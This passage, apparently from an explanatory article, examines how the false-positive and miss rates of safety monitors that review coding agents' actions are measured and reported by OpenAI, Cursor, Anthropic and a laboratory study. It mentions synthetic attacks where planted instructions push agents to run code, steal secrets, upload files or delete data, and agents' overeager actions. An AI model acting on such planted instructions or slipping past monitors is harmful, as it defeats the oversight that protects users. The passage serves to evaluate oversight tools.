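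Before using Auto-review internally, OpenAI measured the 99.1% on requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The monitor wasn't blocking anything, so the test resembles a retrospective shadow run. The 7 denials in the snapshot come from later use, when the monitor was blocking, and nobody has said how many of them were wrong, so the similarity between 0.9% and 0.97% is not evidence that nearly all of those denials were mistakes.

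If every approved request was benign, the false-positive rate on this sample is 0.9%. But users may have carelessly approved some harmful requests. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a test on synthetic cases. If only 1% of the approved requests were harmful and Auto-review denied 90.3% of those too, these correct denials would account for the entire 0.9%. Users had let the approved requests run, so OpenAI could check this by examining the ones Auto-review would have denied.

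Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of requests behind the 99.1%. For the snapshot, which they call illustrative, 7 denials among 720 reviewed actions would give an interval of 0.4% to 2.0% if the denials were independent.

The choice of cases also affects OpenAI's safety figures. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload files. When OpenAI added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the share fell to 90.2%. According to OpenAI, the monitor mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about what the monitor should block.

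### Cursor's block rate

Cursor has published how often its monitor blocks actions, but not how often it is wrong. Gomes and McPeak report a 4% block rate, so if misses are rare, the false-positive rate for reviewed actions is between zero and about 4%.

Gomes and McPeak add that some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but don't say which actions the 40% covers or how many of those blocks were mistakes. The comparison suggests that users face much less friction now, but it doesn't show how many wrong blocks Cursor has eliminated.

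Cursor could calculate a false-positive rate from its 6,122 labeled rows. That rate wouldn't apply directly to the 4%, which comes from customers' use, because the rows come from Cursor's own sessions, with common actions merged.

It would also have to account for verdicts that change between runs. Suppose 6,000 of the rows are benign, and the monitor blocks 100 of them about 40% of the time and never blocks the rest. A single run would produce about 40 false alarms, but could produce 30 or 50 by chance, so the measured rate could range from 0.5% to 0.8%. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation. Gomes and McPeak don't say how many cases still have verdicts that change.

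### A laboratory test of decision models

Laboratory tests can answer more of the five questions, because researchers choose the actions and label them in advance. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. Each model checked a proposed tool call against 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. If the model gave any rule a probability of at least 0.5, the call counted as an interruption.

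Beno first described each rule in one sentence, then added examples of what it does and doesn't cover. With the examples, a model called Jev 1.14 interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%), and detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%.

Jev's false-positive rate was 2.49% per action but only 0.83% per individual rule check. Users experience the higher rate, because one mistaken rule is enough to interrupt a harmless action. The two measures can also rank models differently. Liquid d1-ultra had a lower rate per rule check than Jev, at 0.23%, but it interrupted 15 harmless actions, three more than Jev. Beno recommends measuring interruptions per action.

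The 252 actions came from a test set built around 44 scenarios, so they aren't all independent. Beno resampled whole scenarios and found that the examples reduced interruptions by 25.8 percentage points, with an interval of 13.2 to 40.8. Treating every action as independent would have made the interval less than half as wide. In 16 new scenarios, interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. The resulting 6.7% rate has an interval of about 2% to 16%, even if we treat those 60 actions as independent.

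GPT-6 wrote the test cases and labeled them, then Claude Opus 5.5 labeled them again without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of the labels before resolving the rest. Both followed a written rulebook containing distinctions that the one-sentence definitions left out, so some of Jev's original 77 interruptions may have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. The examples showed Jev how the labelers interpreted the rules, which is still useful to an operator who wants the monitor to follow a particular policy. However, the same two models also wrote the examples, so if both misread a rule, the test would count their mistake as correct.

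The 4.8% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%. Beno's tool calls were invented, and many of the harmless ones were designed to look dangerous. No agent received the verdicts, so the test doesn't include agents retrying or changing their plans in response. Beno also warns that the interruption rates don't estimate how often users would be interrupted in practice.

### Newer versions of the same monitors

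In August 2026, Anthropic reported that changes to auto mode had reduced its miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but it didn't report a new false-positive rate. The classifier's new check on where a push is going could prevent some wrong blocks, while its new rules about sharing data could cause others. The 0.4% false-positive rate is for the March version, so quoting it beside the 7% would combine results from two different monitors. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

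About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a denial, but that figure isn't enough to calculate the false-positive rate. If denials were independent, a block rate of 0.4% with 26 reviewed actions per session would produce it, but so would a block rate of 1% with 10 reviewed actions per session. Some of the denials may also have been correct.

The users are also changing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Its published data cover only Claude Code, and people using the other apps may ask for very different actions than Anthropic's employees do.

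OpenAI's April figures also predate a newer version of Auto-review, which Anthropic mentions in its August announcement. A monitor's behavior may change even if its version name doesn't. When Beno sent identical requests to two hosted models two weeks apart, the share of violations they detected changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A published rate should therefore be accompanied by the test date and the monitor's version.

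A company that had run the earlier example of a shadow deployment, with 24,000 reviewed actions and 67 false alarms, could answer all five questions in one sentence:

> In May 2026, we ran version 4 of the monitor on 1,900 of our engineers' coding sessions, without the power to block actions. It flagged 67 of about 24,000 benign actions sent to it for review, a false-positive rate of 0.28% (95% interval 0.20% to 0.38%, resampling whole sessions). Two reviewers labeled the actions from the session records and observed outcomes, without seeing the monitor's verdicts.
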